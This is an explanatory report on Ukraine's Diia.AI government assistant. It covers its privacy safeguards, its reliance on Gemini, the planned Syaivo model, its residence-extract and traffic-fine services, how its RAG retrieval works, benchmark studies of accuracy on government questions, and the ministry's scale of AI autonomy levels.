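Under the ministry's non-binding recommendations of April 2026, an organisation should establish a legal basis for using personal data before it launches an AI agent. It should also prepare a privacy notice that discloses whether outside models are involved and whether data goes to other companies. The recommendations also include audits of providers, regular tests for vulnerabilities and limits on how long an agent keeps data. Glavcom reported in June that a working group was due to draft a binding AI law by the end of 2026.

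The Ministry of Digital Transformation's privacy notice for Diia's digital education platform names who owns and processes the data, what the ministry collects and why, and which third parties receive it. An equivalent notice for Diia.AI is hard to find, though users may see one when they log in and give consent.

In its announcements about Diia.AI, the ministry does not mention an independent audit or an outside security test. It describes Gemini as certified to the highest security standards but does not name them. A certificate for Google's model would not show whether Diia's gateway keeps personal data from the model. Testers could measure that by sending the gateway several thousand Ukrainian messages containing invented names, addresses and numbers, then counting how many of those details reached the model. Publishing the results would support the ministry's claim more than another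 description of the design would.

### Dependence on Google

Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, told Marchandon and Lo Nostro that Ukraine removes personal data from requests because officials "don't control those models", and he called Gemini an "interim" solution. Gemini runs only on Google's servers, so Google can change it, restrict it or switch it off. Google currently supplies the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) for free, but the ministry would have to find the money if Google began to charge. According to Apolitical, the ministry's AI centre has named cost, capacity and sovereignty as long-term questions.

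If Diia.AI lost access to Gemini, the services would continue, since people could still order an income certificate through the web form. They would not have the chat until the ministry connected another model.

To address the problem, Kyslyi favours models that Ukraine can run on its own servers, whatever country they come from. He regards the model as "essentially a commodity". He thinks Ukraine's need for this independence was confirmed when a US government order made the AI company Anthropic cut off access to powerful models.

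The Ministry of Economy, Environment and Agriculture already works this way, using Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download, to help officials assess licence applications. Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process* quotes a deputy minister as saying that a fully closed environment with no external cloud was needed. The models run in a Ukrainian data centre, according to dev.ua's *Google Deepmind told how LLM Gemma is used in Ukraine*. Google cannot remotely switch off a copy that Ukraine runs itself, but Ukraine would still rely on Google for new versions.

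Local servers have their own risks. Root Nation's *Diia AI LLM* points out that keeping data in Ukraine does not make it secure, and that hackers have repeatedly attacked Ukrainian registries. In February 2026, the ministry praised Gemma for giving Ukraine full control over its data, and in the same announcement credited Google's cloud with protecting government data from Russian missiles. A local model would give Ukraine more control over Diia.AI but could leave the service more exposed to physical attack.

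### Syaivo, the planned national model

Ukraine is also building a national language model, Syaivo ("radiance"), on Gemma. In June 2025, the ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar agreed to develop it. Економічна правда reported in June 2026 that Kyivstar builds and pays for the model, while the ministry coordinates the experts and the training data. Building on an existing model is much less work than starting from nothing. Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's chief AI officer, told Intelligent CIO Europe that the main task was to train it further on Ukraine's own data.

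Syaivo, the national language model, is well behind schedule. The first version was due by December 2025, and the ministry then promised a public test for late spring 2026. In June the team was still finishing a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mainly as a rehearsal for training a larger one. By August, Oksana Ferchuk, now head of the ministry, expected a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*.

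Reports conflict on whether Syaivo will replace Gemini in Diia.AI. Ferchuk told Економічна правда that she did not think the model would be connected with Diia. But InternetUA, summarizing another interview with her that same month, listed Diia.AI among the future services that Syaivo would support. In the first interview, she may have meant only that the public would not get access to Syaivo through Diia, since she was asked where people would use it. The reports also disagree on whether the developers are using Gemma 3 or Gemma 4.

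If Diia.AI moves to a model on government servers, users' messages would no longer have to go to Google. The ministry could then give the model details that the gateway now removes from messages, and perhaps some registry data. That could make the answers more useful, but it would also remove a safeguard, because a model that holds personal data can reveal it by mistake.

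## May 2026: residence extracts and traffic fines in the app

### The launch on 14 May

Diia.AI reached the phone app eight months after it opened on the portal. Borniakov announced the launch at Mintsyfra Summit 2026, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026). Mintsyfra is the everyday Ukrainian name for the Ministry of Digital Transformation. From 14 May, anyone who updated the app could tap a Diia.AI icon in the middle of the bottom panel and write what they needed.

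The assistant offered three services in the app: residence extracts for adults, residence extracts for children, and traffic fine notifications with a way to pay. Income certificates stayed on the portal, so users still had to know whether the app or the portal offered the service they wanted. Dovhaniuk reports in *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application* that the app's assistant can also explain how to get other certificates. Someone who asks it for an income certificate presumably gets directions to the portal.

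The launch was an open beta. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine warned that the agent "is still learning" and asked people to try the three services and test it with varied requests. The announcement does not suggest that an extract issued during the beta is provisional or that a payment might be invalid.

Diia's announcement on Telegram said the assistant can "inform about" fines, while the ministry lists paying them as a service. ForkLog's *AI Agent Introduced in Ukraine’s Diia App* reproduces Diia's list of the assistant's abilities. The two descriptions are compatible because the assistant sends a payment link and the driver makes the payment.

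### A residence extract for an adult

An adult begins by asking for the document, for example with "I need a residency certificate". Its formal name is an extract from the register of the territorial community (a Ukrainian municipality), and the app's menu lists it as a "residence extract". The State Migration Service of Ukraine and the Eastern Europe Foundation both put "certificate of registration" in quotation marks when they announced the ordinary service, evidently because readers would recognise the phrase. A menu usually shows one name for each service, but a language model can accept any of these names.

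Diia then prompts the user to select the person the extract is for, according to Komersant Ukrainian. The model therefore doesn't have to infer who that is from a message like "we need proof of address".

Ordinary software looks up the record. The launch announcements do not name the registry, but the app's existing extract uses the State Migration Service's information system. The chat almost certainly does too, since a separate source of addresses could produce official extracts that disagree. The user does not enter any dates, because the extract shows the register's contents at the time of issue.

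The chat shows the status of the request and then the finished document, which the user can download to their phone. An income certificate goes to the user's account on the portal instead.

Diia's software can attach the document to the conversation without including it in the text sent to Google's cloud, so Gemini does not have to receive the address. A follow-up question about the address would raise the same difficulty as a question about an insurance record.

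A request can still fail if the register has no record of the person. Bereziuk, in *On the “Diia” portal, it is now possible to update data*, describes a separate portal service for such cases. Signs that someone needs it include an error when ordering the extract, an outdated address, or a wrong registration date in the digital passport. The launch announcements do not list this correction among the tasks people can complete in the chat, so at best the assistant can recognise the problem and direct the user to the portal.

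### Extracts for one child or several

Parents make the same kind of request and then tick the child they need the extract for. According to Dovhaniuk, they can also tick all their children, so one request could produce an extract for each. The portal's form asks for one birth certificate, so parents would presumably have to fill it in once per child.

The login establishes who the user is, but Diia also needs a record showing that the user is the child's parent. On the portal, the parent helps establish this link by entering details from the birth certificate. In the chat, the parent chooses from a list of children, so Diia must find them first. It most likely uses the Ministry of Justice's birth records, which identify a child's parents. The launch announcements do not describe this check, although it is the most sensitive step in the service, because a stranger who was wrongly issued an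 extract would learn where a child is registered as living.

Asking parents to tick names is probably safer than having the model identify the child from the message. A parent may write "for my youngest", use a pet name, or have two children with similar names. Gemini may also receive only a placeholder where the parent typed a name. With a list, the model only has to recognise that someone wants an extract for a child, and ordinary software can show the names and record the choice.

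A parent whose child is missing from the list could try the portal, where the form asks for the birth certificate directly. This would not help if the child is also missing from the municipality's register, because the portal needs that record too.

### What people use the extract for, and its legal force

People present the extract when they apply for administrative or social services. According to Bereziuk, parents need one when a child starts kindergarten. The Eastern Europe Foundation also mentions its use in the paperwork for taking a child abroad.

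The extract has full legal force on paper and on a screen. Finance.ua explained in August 2026 that Article 26 of the governing law gives both forms equal force, and that people can use a printout from the Diia app if it carries the QR code. A printout helps when an office still wants a paper copy for its files. The launch announcements do not mention a QR code on extracts from the chat. If Diia runs the same procedure for both routes, as it appears to for income certificates, the document should be identical, but a user who plans to print it may want to check for the code.

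The law defines the extract as confirming what the register contains about a person's address at a particular date and time, so someone who registers at a new address needs a new extract. The definition also covers extracts confirming that the register has no such record, which Diia's ordinary service does not provide.

Finance.ua cites Regulation No. 822, under which people can show an old booklet-style passport or a temporary citizen's certificate instead of the extract. Under the same regulation, a person who has fled their home within Ukraine has to submit a separate certificate to confirm their displacement. Someone from an occupied town might ask the assistant for "proof of where I live now" and need that certificate instead of the extract. A model that matched the request to the nearest available service would return a valid document that doesn't solve the person's problem.

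### Is the chat faster than the menu?

Official accounts differ on how long an extract takes. In its launch announcement, the ministry promised an adult's extract "in minutes" and a child's "instantly". EGAP's *Diia.AI on smartphones* also gave "a matter of minutes" for adults. Six days after the launch, the ministry's instructions in Komersant Ukrainian gave "within seconds" for both.

None of these sources reports measured times. The shorter figure may describe a good case or count only the time after the user has selected a person. Extracts for adults are unlikely to take minutes while those for children arrive at once, because both should come from the same registry.

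The older routes were about as fast. The State Migration Service said an extract ordered through the app's menu took "a few minutes". Sheredeha said in *An excerpt of the place of residence can now be obtained* that it took "just a minute" on the portal. All these figures come from official announcements. They overlap too much to show that the chat is faster, and, as with income certificates, there is no obvious reason why it should be.

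The two routes also take a similar number of actions. The menu route has three steps, and in the chat the user taps the icon, types a sentence and selects a person. The chat again helps most when someone doesn't know the document's official name, and it may save time for parents who need several extracts at once.

The ministry has kept the older ways to order a residence extract. On 3 December 2026 the local news site Puls Zaporizhzhia published instructions for ordering one through the portal or the app, including for a child. People could therefore still get the document if the chat failed.

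### A traffic fine arrives in the chat

When a driver receives a traffic fine, the assistant posts a notice in the chat with the date, the amount and details of the violation. The driver presses a button to pay, and a receipt then appears in the chat. The ministry calls this a proactive service, meaning one that the state offers before the person asks.

The ministry hasn't described how the software composes the notices, and it may not use a language model at all. Ordinary software can detect a new fine and put its date and amount into a fixed message. That would also be the better design, because a model that wrote each message might get a figure wrong, and sending fine records to Gemini would conflict with the promise to keep registry data out of Google's cloud. If the notices are fixed messages, the AI does less in this service than in any of the others, even though this one looks the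 most like the work of an independent agent. The model would be useful only when the driver replied, for example to ask what the violation means or how long there is to pay.

The ministry's "payment link" and Komersant Ukrainian's "pay button" are probably the same thing. Neither account lists the payment methods, but Diia's existing fines service accepts card details, Apple Pay and Google Pay, according to UNN's *Diya adds photos and videos of road violations to auto-fixation fines*. The chat probably opens that service's payment page.

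### Where the fine data comes from

The police and other bodies that issue fines create the records, and Diia retrieves them from a registry, as Infotech's *Parking fines are now available in the Diia and the Driver's Dashboard* describes for the existing service. Infotech is a state enterprise that develops the service with the two ministries responsible for Diia and the police. Drivers who already have a digital driving licence or vehicle registration certificate in Diia need no further setup, presumably because those documents let Diia match a fine to the right user.

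The service first showed violations that cameras had recorded or patrol officers had penalised, and later added parking fines in Lviv, Zhytomyr, Khmelnytskyi, Dnipro, Drohobych, Bila Tserkva and Vinnytsia, according to Korabelov.info's *“Diia” shows parking fines online, but not yet in Mykolaiv*. Kyiv was not on that first list. The ministry mentions only "traffic fines" in its announcement of the chat, so it is unclear whether the chat also shows parking fines. A driver who sees no notice there may still have a fine.

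Since January 2025, Diia has shown photographs and video of traffic violations recorded by cameras, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *New “Actions” feature* (2025). Accounts of the chat mention a fine's date, amount and details but not these images, so a driver who doubts a fine may have to leave the chat and open the ordinary fines service to see the evidence.

### The half-price discount, with an example

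Ukraine's Ministry of Internal Affairs, which oversees the police, treats a fine as settled if the driver pays 50% of it within 10 days. The discount applies to camera and parking fines but not to fines that a patrol officer issues directly, according to the page *Payment of traffic fines* from the bank PUMB.

The fine is 340 hryvnias for exceeding the speed limit by more than 20 km/h and 1,700 hryvnias for exceeding it by more than 50 km/h, according to patrol police figures from January 2025 reported by UNN. If a camera records a car at 75 km/h where the limit is 50, the driver owes 340 hryvnias, or 170 with the discount. At 105 km/h on the same road, the driver would owe 1,700 hryvnias, or 850 with the discount. If a patrol officer issued the second fine instead, the driver would owe the full 1,700 hryvnias, even if they paid the same day.

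Sources disagree on how to count the 10 days. PUMB counts ordinary days from when the driver receives the decision, and the Interior Ministry also gives "10 days". The patrol police, as quoted by UNN, gave 10 banking days, which exclude weekends. If the driver in the example received the decision on Monday, 1 June 2026, the period would end on 11 June counting ordinary days, or 15 June counting banking days. Paying by 11 June satisfies both counts, but paying a day or two earlier is safer because PUMB says the money has to reach the account within the period.

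It is unclear from the accounts of the chat whether the payment button automatically offers the lower amount. PUMB tells its customers to calculate the discount themselves, and a driver who relied on a button for 340 hryvnias could pay twice what was necessary. It is also unclear whether a notice in the chat counts as receiving the decision. If it does, the period could begin before the driver opens the app, so it is safer to count from the date of the notice.

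If a driver doesn't pay within the period for voluntary payment, the case can go to the state enforcement service, which can forcibly collect the money. A lawyer warns in Vgorode.ua's *Як оскаржити штраф за перевищення швидкості у 2026 році* ("How to dispute a speeding fine in 2026") that drivers may then have their bank accounts blocked. A prompt notice therefore helps drivers avoid enforcement as well as get the discount, especially if they no longer live at the address where the post arrives.

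### When someone else was driving

Because a camera identifies a car's number plate and not its driver, the police fine the registered owner. If the vehicle register names a "proper user", a person who lawfully drives a car that belongs to someone else, that person gets the fine instead.

During the first year of the full-scale invasion, people fled in cars borrowed from relatives, neighbours and sometimes strangers. *The driver, not the owner of the car, should be responsible* (2022), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine, explains that the fines went to the lender because borrowing a car does not change its owner. At that time, owners could register a proper user only at one of the ministry's service centres. By April 2023, they could do it in the Diia app for any period from one day to several years, and the app had just added a way to cancel the registration early, according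 to the Podilsk District Administration in the Odesa region.

The problem lasts longer for owners who "sell" a car by giving the buyer a power of attorney, then lose touch with the buyer and keep receiving fines. The Podilsk District Administration warned in February 2026 that a power of attorney does not transfer ownership, which requires a sale contract and a new registration. Diia.AI would presumably deliver these fines to the original owner, but it cannot fix the registration that causes them.

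According to one sentence in the ministry's instructions in Komersant Ukrainian, once a fine has arrived, the driver of a car registered to someone else can "take responsibility or appeal the decision directly in the chat". That sentence is the only source here for this function, which the ministry's launch announcement and the accounts from EGAP, Dovhaniuk and ForkLog do not mention.

The instructions also do not explain how a case passes from one person's Diia account to another's. The notice should go to the car's owner or proper user, because their names are in the register. A friend who borrowed the car for an afternoon is neither, so the fine would not normally appear in the friend's chat. To take responsibility there, the friend would need some way to receive the fine from the owner or find it by its number.

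Taking responsibility for a fine has legal consequences for both the driver and the car's owner. Article 279-3 of Ukraine's Code of Administrative Offences governs when the person held responsible for a camera fine is released from liability. A woman who challenged the article in 2021 argued that it forces that person to prove their innocence, according to a note from the Constitutional Court of Ukraine. If the chat lets the actual driver accept the fine, the owner might not have to do this. But Diia would have to be sure that the driver had agreed, or owners could pass their fines to other people. One safeguard would be to have the driver confirm from their own account, perhaps with Diia.Signature.

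### Disputing a fine

A driver can appeal a fine by complaining to the patrol police department or filing a claim in a district court. Dina Dryzhakova, a lawyer interviewed by Vgorode.ua, recommends the court because the police rarely cancel their own decisions. The driver has 10 days to appeal, starting from the date of the decision if a patrol officer issued the fine, or from the date the driver receives it if it came from a camera. Someone who misses the deadline for a good reason has to ask for more time and explain the delay.

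The driver also needs a ground for the appeal and supporting evidence. The camera may have misread a letter on the plate, another car may be using a copy of the plate, or someone else may have been driving. Dryzhakova suggests first checking the photographs in Diia or the online driver's account, then collecting evidence such as dashcam video or documents showing that the car was somewhere else. Once a court opens the case, enforcement and the voluntary payment period pause until the final decision.

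A chat could explain the two routes, calculate the deadline and draft the complaint. But none of the accounts of Diia.AI describes a user uploading evidence, signing a claim or receiving a case number in the chat, steps one would expect if people could complete an appeal there. The assistant probably starts or explains the process, and the driver files the complaint elsewhere. Its handling of a similar problem supports this. In November 2026 Zakon i Biznes, a Ukrainian legal newspaper, reported that when people find a loan they never took out in their credit history, Diia.AI tells them where to apply but does not submit the application for them.

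The discount and the right to appeal expire at about the same time. A driver who receives a doubtful fine for 340 hryvnias can press a button and pay 170, or spend the same 10 days gathering evidence for a court. Most drivers already leave fines undisputed because the procedure is complicated, according to Auto24, the motoring section of the news site 24 Kanal. The chat makes paying even easier, because it completes payments but only explains appeals. This is convenient when the fine is correct, but it may lead more people to pay for someone else's violation when a camera has misread a plate. A link to the photographs beside the payment button would be a simple way to reduce that risk.

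### What the chat adds for drivers

The chat adds less for fines than for extracts, because Diia already showed drivers new fines without being asked. dev.ua's *You can pay parking fines at “Diia”* reports that the app's ordinary service retrieved a new fine from the registry, displayed it immediately and took the payment. Drivers could also view and pay fines through the Interior Ministry's app, website and Telegram bot, and the ministry's services send notifications of new ones. Payment was also possible at the scene or at any bank, according to UNN's *Drivers in Ukraine received clear instructions on how to pay fines*.

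The notice, the payment button and the receipt are now in one conversation, where the driver can also ask questions. This may help someone who doesn't understand the violation or the deadline, if the answers are right. Drivers who only want to pay gain very little, because the older notification already led to a payment page.

Having notices in Diia could also protect people from fraud. In November 2026 Regionews reported that criminals were imitating the Interior Ministry's Telegram bot and sending drivers notices of fines that did not exist. A driver who gets such a message can check whether the fine appears in Diia. Outsiders would find it much harder to place a false notice there than to create a similar-looking Telegram account. But as people get used to paying fines from a chat message, fraudulent messages may seem more natural.

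Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, still listed residence extracts and traffic fines among Diia.AI's services in a September 2026 column for 24 Kanal. The table compares both with the income certificate.

| Service | Where Diia.AI offered it in May 2026 | Who starts it | What the user must do | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence extract for an adult | App | The user | Ask for it, select the person, download the file | The extract, in the chat |
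| Residence extract for a child | App | The parent | Ask for it, tick one child or all of them, download the file | The extract or extracts, in the chat |
| Traffic fine | App | Diia | Check the details, press the payment button and pay | A receipt, in the chat |
| Income certificate | Portal | The user | Ask for it and give the period | The certificate, in the user's portal account |

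## How Diia.AI suggests services for a situation the user describes

In May 2026 Diia.AI could complete only a few services: income certificates on the portal, and residence extracts and traffic fines in the app. For most other needs, the user describes a situation, and the assistant suggests a suitable state service and explains how to apply. Fedorov's launch article, *Diia.AI*, lists this matching separately from delivering a service in the chat.

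A language model can probably help most by matching people's situations to services, because people cannot look for a programme they have never heard of. The model also has more opportunity to make mistakes here than with an income certificate, because it writes the answer itself, while ordinary software fills in the certificate. Someone who gets bad advice may miss a deadline or never apply.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

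A language model that answers from its training alone may describe outdated rules or make up a plausible requirement (a "hallucination"). To reduce hallucinations, Diia.AI uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and the model answers from them. Ovcharenko presents RAG as the team's way to fight misinformation. Korovin, who worked on the launch as a product manager, also mentions the portal assistant's RAG architecture in *AI as a Product*, another conference talk summary.

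Neither summary describes the design in detail, but most RAG systems work in a similar way. Marynych (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation for Ukrainian Government Services*, a bachelor's thesis at Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, built and compared several. A system of this kind would handle the message "I need to get a subsidy" as follows:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the service descriptions into short passages. Marynych used a government dataset of 2,160 services, with details such as costs, processing times and grounds for refusal.
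2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When the message arrives, the same model turns it into numbers too, and software finds the passages closest to it.
4. In some systems, a second model called a reranker compares these passages with the message and puts the most relevant first.
5. Software sends the message and the best passages to the language model, which writes an answer from them.

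A common measure of closeness in the third step is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction. In an invented example, the user's message becomes (0.9, 0.3), a passage about help with utility bills becomes (0.8, 0.4), and one about car registration becomes (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results and dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives a similarity of 0.99 for utility bills and 0.42 for cars. The software picks the passage about utility bills, although the user never mentioned utilities. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

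Software can match a message about a rocket strike with the compensation programme, even if the user doesn't know the programme's name.

RAG reduces invented answers because the model receives the text of the relevant rules and has to guess less. When a rule changes, staff can replace the document without retraining the model. They can also check which passages an answer came from.

Mistakes can still occur at every step. The document may be out of date, or software may pick the wrong passage or cut one off before an important condition. Marynych also warns that models add unsupported details, combine passages incorrectly or rely on their training instead of the documents. Standard RAG systems search only once, as Google Cloud explains, so when an answer depends on three documents, the model may get one and guess the rest. Answers about benefits often depend on several rules, for example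 when a displaced veteran with children asks what support is available.

### Retrieval or fine-tuning

Fedorov's claim that the team fine-tuned Gemini on Diia's content has less support. Ukraine's two entries in the OECD database repeat it, but they largely copy his article. Korovin, like Ovcharenko, mentions RAG but not fine-tuning in his summary.

Fedorov also writes that the team uses people's ratings to "fine-tune the assistant", so he may use "fine-tune" to mean any kind of improvement. There is good evidence that Diia.AI uses RAG, but the claim that the team fine-tuned Gemini is unconfirmed. Fine-tuning would also be an awkward way to keep up with fees and eligibility rules, since the team would have to retrain the model after each change.

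### "I need to get a subsidy"

According to Komersant Ukrainian, the ministry used this request as an example when it explained the app's assistant in May 2026. In Ukraine, "subsidy" usually means the housing subsidy, which covers part of a household's utility costs when they are high relative to its income. The Pension Fund of Ukraine has decided on applications for this subsidy since December 2022.

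A good answer would name the housing subsidy, or first ask which kind of support the user means, and then explain the conditions and how to apply. The ministry has not published the assistant's answer. According to its instructions, the user receives either a finished document or a step-by-step guide. The assistant cannot issue a subsidy as a document, so the user should expect a guide, perhaps with a link to the form.

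The user must then apply outside the chat, for example on the Diia portal. According to UNDP's *Simplified application for a subsidy can now be submitted in 10 minutes* (2024), the form used to take half an hour but is now faster because state registers automatically supply most of the required documents. The Pension Fund decides whether the household qualifies.

There is no sign that users could complete any part of the subsidy application in the chat in May 2026. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine named three services in the app and one on the portal, and the subsidy was not among them. The income certificate came closest to helping with the paperwork, but applicants probably don't need one if the form already uses data from the registers.

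For the subsidy, the assistant can identify the service and explain it, which may save someone a frustrating search. The user still has to open the form, submit the application and wait for a decision. Once the form is open, ordinary software does much of the remaining paperwork, as it already did 18 months before Diia.AI existed. The ministry's claim that after a request like this one the AI "handles all the bureaucratic work" while the user gets on with their life is therefore wrong for the subsidy. It fits a residence extract much better, since the chat delivers the finished document.

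### A damaged home

If a user writes that their home is damaged, the assistant suggests eVidnovlennia, the state programme that some English sources call eRestoration. It explains how to submit photographs and send an application to the commission that considers the claim. *AI assistant launched on Diia portal*, a news report from September 2025, also describes the conversation as ending with instructions.

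This falls short of Fedorov's plan of May 2025, in which the assistant itself would send the application. It is still useful to someone who has just lost part of their home and does not know where to start, but they have to do most of the work themselves.

The OECD's October 2025 entry limits the example to damage from military action. Someone whose ceiling has collapsed after a burst pipe may describe the damage in much the same words but need different help. The assistant has to ask about the cause, or it may recommend a programme they don't qualify for.

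According to RazomUA's *The State Learned to Listen*, the developers set the assistant to decline social and political topics, including the war. RazomUA suggests that it might therefore refuse a question about payments for displaced people from occupied areas. The damaged-home example shows that the assistant accepts some questions connected with the war, but the ministry has not explained which ones it declines.

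### Opening a sole proprietorship

Sources disagree most about whether the assistant registers a sole proprietor itself or only helps the user do it. In *The worldʼs first state AI assistant appeared on the “Diia” portal*, Bakun lists opening and closing a sole proprietorship among the things the assistant helps with. Lviv IT Cluster (2025) repeats Kitsoft's example of the assistant registering an entrepreneur. RazomUA writes that the user gets instructions or the service itself.

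In March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine wrote that the assistant gave guidance on more than 150 services. The ministry's lists of services that people could complete in the chat do not include business registration, so a person who wanted to open a business most likely received instructions and then filled in the registration form on the portal.

Existing business owners could get more than general advice from the chat, because its answers can depend on their own records. Digital State UA reports that the assistant retrieves register data about a user's property or sole proprietorship, and Apolitical reports that it also retrieves the user's tax group. But looking up a business is much simpler than registering one, since it doesn't change the state's records.

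### A veteran asking about business grants

The ministry recommends that a veteran who wants to start a business tell Diia.AI this, and the assistant should then suggest suitable grants or benefits. If it mentions a grant of 250,000 hryvnias, the ministry suggests asking about the conditions. The conversation ends with information about the grant, and the ministry does not mention any way to apply for it in the chat.

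It is unclear whether the assistant checks the user's status in a register or accepts what they write. Accepting the user's word should do little harm at this stage, because whoever awards the grant can check their status. The greater risk is that the assistant leaves out a condition and the veteran spends days preparing an application that cannot succeed.

In October 2025, Ovcharenko still described grant suggestions as a plan, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. The planned service would offer grants to someone registering as an entrepreneur without being asked. The veteran in the ministry's example asks for help, so the assistant could already answer him without the planned feature.

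Veterans can also ask a separate chatbot on Veteran Pro, the Ministry of Veterans Affairs portal. In dev.ua's *You can bombard him with questions even at 2 am*, deputy minister Oleg Shymansky describes it as a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system with several layers of checks. Several models identify what the user wants, and another writes an answer. The system then evaluates the answer separately and generates a new one if necessary. Public accounts of Diia.AI do not mention a similar check on the accuracy of finished answers. The veterans' chatbot cannot issue certificates, but Shymansky wants to add that feature.

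The table shows how the four examples most likely ended in May 2026. The instructions may come with a link, but there is no promise of one in the official accounts.

| What the user describes | What the assistant suggests | What the chat provides | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A need for a subsidy | Probably the housing subsidy | Instructions | Apply on the portal or through the Pension Fund |
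| A damaged home | eVidnovlennia | Instructions | Submit photographs and an application to the commission |
| A plan to open a sole proprietorship | Registration as an entrepreneur | Instructions | Fill in the registration form |
| A veteran's plan to start a business | Grants and benefits | Information about the options and their conditions | Choose a grant and apply for it |

### What is known about Diia.AI's accuracy

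The ministry has not published an error rate for the assistant's advice. Ovcharenko's talk summary lists "unpredictable LLM hallucinations" among the problems the team faced when moving from a controlled demonstration to a live service. It does not say how often they occurred or how many remained after the team added RAG.

Vague questions probably cause some of the poor answers. Korovin says that people struggle to write good prompts and that his team guides them with "hybrid interfaces", which presumably combine a chat with buttons or menus. The ministry's advice to be specific suggests the same problem. It also weakens the promise that users need only describe their situation in a sentence, since people who don't know the system may not know which details matter.

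Users' ratings should help the team find irrelevant or confusing answers. They are much less likely to reveal mistakes that are stated confidently, because someone wrongly told that they do not qualify for a grant may find the answer clear and rate it as effective. The ministry could learn more by having experts check a random sample of answers against the rules.

Apolitical reports user satisfaction above 80% in the initial rollout, but does not say how many people responded or what they were asked. The figure may also combine people who wanted advice with people who ordered income certificates. If certificate users made up 60% of respondents and were all satisfied, the total would reach 80% even if only half of the others were satisfied. Satisfaction is also a weak measure of accuracy.

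Diia's customer support uses an AI consultant that is separate from Diia.AI. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine reports that this consultant resolves more than 90% of enquiries, in about five seconds each, but a resolved enquiry was not necessarily answered correctly.

There is also little outside evidence. Press reports on the two launches mostly repeat the ministry's examples, and no journalist appears to have published a systematic test of the assistant's advice. Borniakov's remarks at the DOU Day conference, which dev.ua reported, describe users' attempts to break the assistant but not how well it answers ordinary questions.

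### Tests of other systems on government questions

The three studies below measured how well language models answer questions about government services. None of them tested Diia.AI or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models may do better than those tested.

Marynych's thesis is closest to Diia.AI's task. He used a language model to generate 500 questions about Ukrainian services, then checked them by hand. Most were about facts such as a cost, a processing time or a list of documents. Another model graded each answer as inaccurate, partly correct or correct, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point.

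GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored an average of 30% without documents, 36% with basic RAG and 42% with a reranker. The best versions, which could also search the web, reached 43%. On a separate measure of factual correctness, basic RAG scored 25%, compared with 27% without documents and 37% for the best version. The grading was sometimes harsh, and one answer almost identical to the reference received only half a point. The results still suggest that adding documents doesn't guarantee good answers, and that a lot depends on how well the system selects them.

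Models scored much higher on British questions. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, generated 22,066 questions and answers from the UK government's website and tested 11 models on some of them, without letting the models look anything up. When the models also saw no example answers, their average scores ranged from 0.745 to 0.873 out of 1, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.815.

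To calculate these scores, the researchers' software split each answer into separate claims and compared them with a reference answer. Precision is the share of claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1. The final score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the reference contains five facts and a model makes ten claims, six of which the reference supports. Precision is 0.6, recall is 1, and the score is 0.75, even though the reference doesn't support four of the claims. Those four are not necessarily false, because the reference may leave out true information.

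Scores also varied widely between questions, so a model with a good average could still give some very poor answers. The models almost never declined to answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.37% without example answers and 1.58% with three. Gemini 3 Flash declined 0.8% of the time without examples. This is a problem for anyone seeking advice about benefits, since a wrong answer may look just as confident as a correct one.

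The British scores are not directly comparable with Marynych's, because the grading differs and the models' training data probably included much of the UK government's website. The training data likely covered Ukrainian service rules less well, which makes retrieval more important for Diia.AI.

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question had eight options, and a model had to select every correct option and no others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3%. On a sample of 150 questions, it scored 77.3%, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7%. The models averaged 56.7% on local services and 65.6% on federal ones.

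RAG with a single search improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over answering from training alone. Letting the models decide when to search, and search again if necessary, improved it by 10 points. This also introduced a new source of error, because some models rarely searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 13.5% of questions and scored 62.4%.

To find out why answers were wrong, Liu and colleagues gave each model the correct government page for every question it had failed. They attributed 72.1% of the failures to the model not searching or not finding that page. Searching should be easier for Diia.AI because its developers can choose the documents in advance instead of relying on the open web. But Marynych's systems had a similar advantage and still performed poorly.

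Better search would not fix every error. Depending on the model, 2.3% to 4.8% of failed questions remained wrong even when the model was given the correct page. In one case, GPT-5.4 quoted the relevant text and still chose the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest stronger reasoning support for such questions, or passing them to a person.

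## How much Diia.AI does on its own, and who answers for its errors

No public account of Diia.AI describes staff checking its answers or documents before users receive them. A lack of such checks would matter little if the assistant only made suggestions, but much more if it acted by itself. The ministry's April 2026 recommendations, *From AI Assistants to AI Agents*, help tell the two apart because they rank AI systems by how much they do without a person.

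### The levels of autonomy

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contains no AI, or works like a calculator | Everything |
| I | Suggests text or recommendations | Chooses, edits and acts |
| II | Carries out narrow tasks with tools | Approves almost every result before it takes effect |
| III | Acts within set rules and passes unusual or risky cases to a person | Supervises, can veto, and confirms irreversible actions |
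| IV | Plans and carries out long tasks within a defined area | Approves irreversible or risky actions |
| V | Starts and finishes actions without approval | Reads reports afterwards |

The ministry calls this scale indicative, and other organisations divide autonomy differently.

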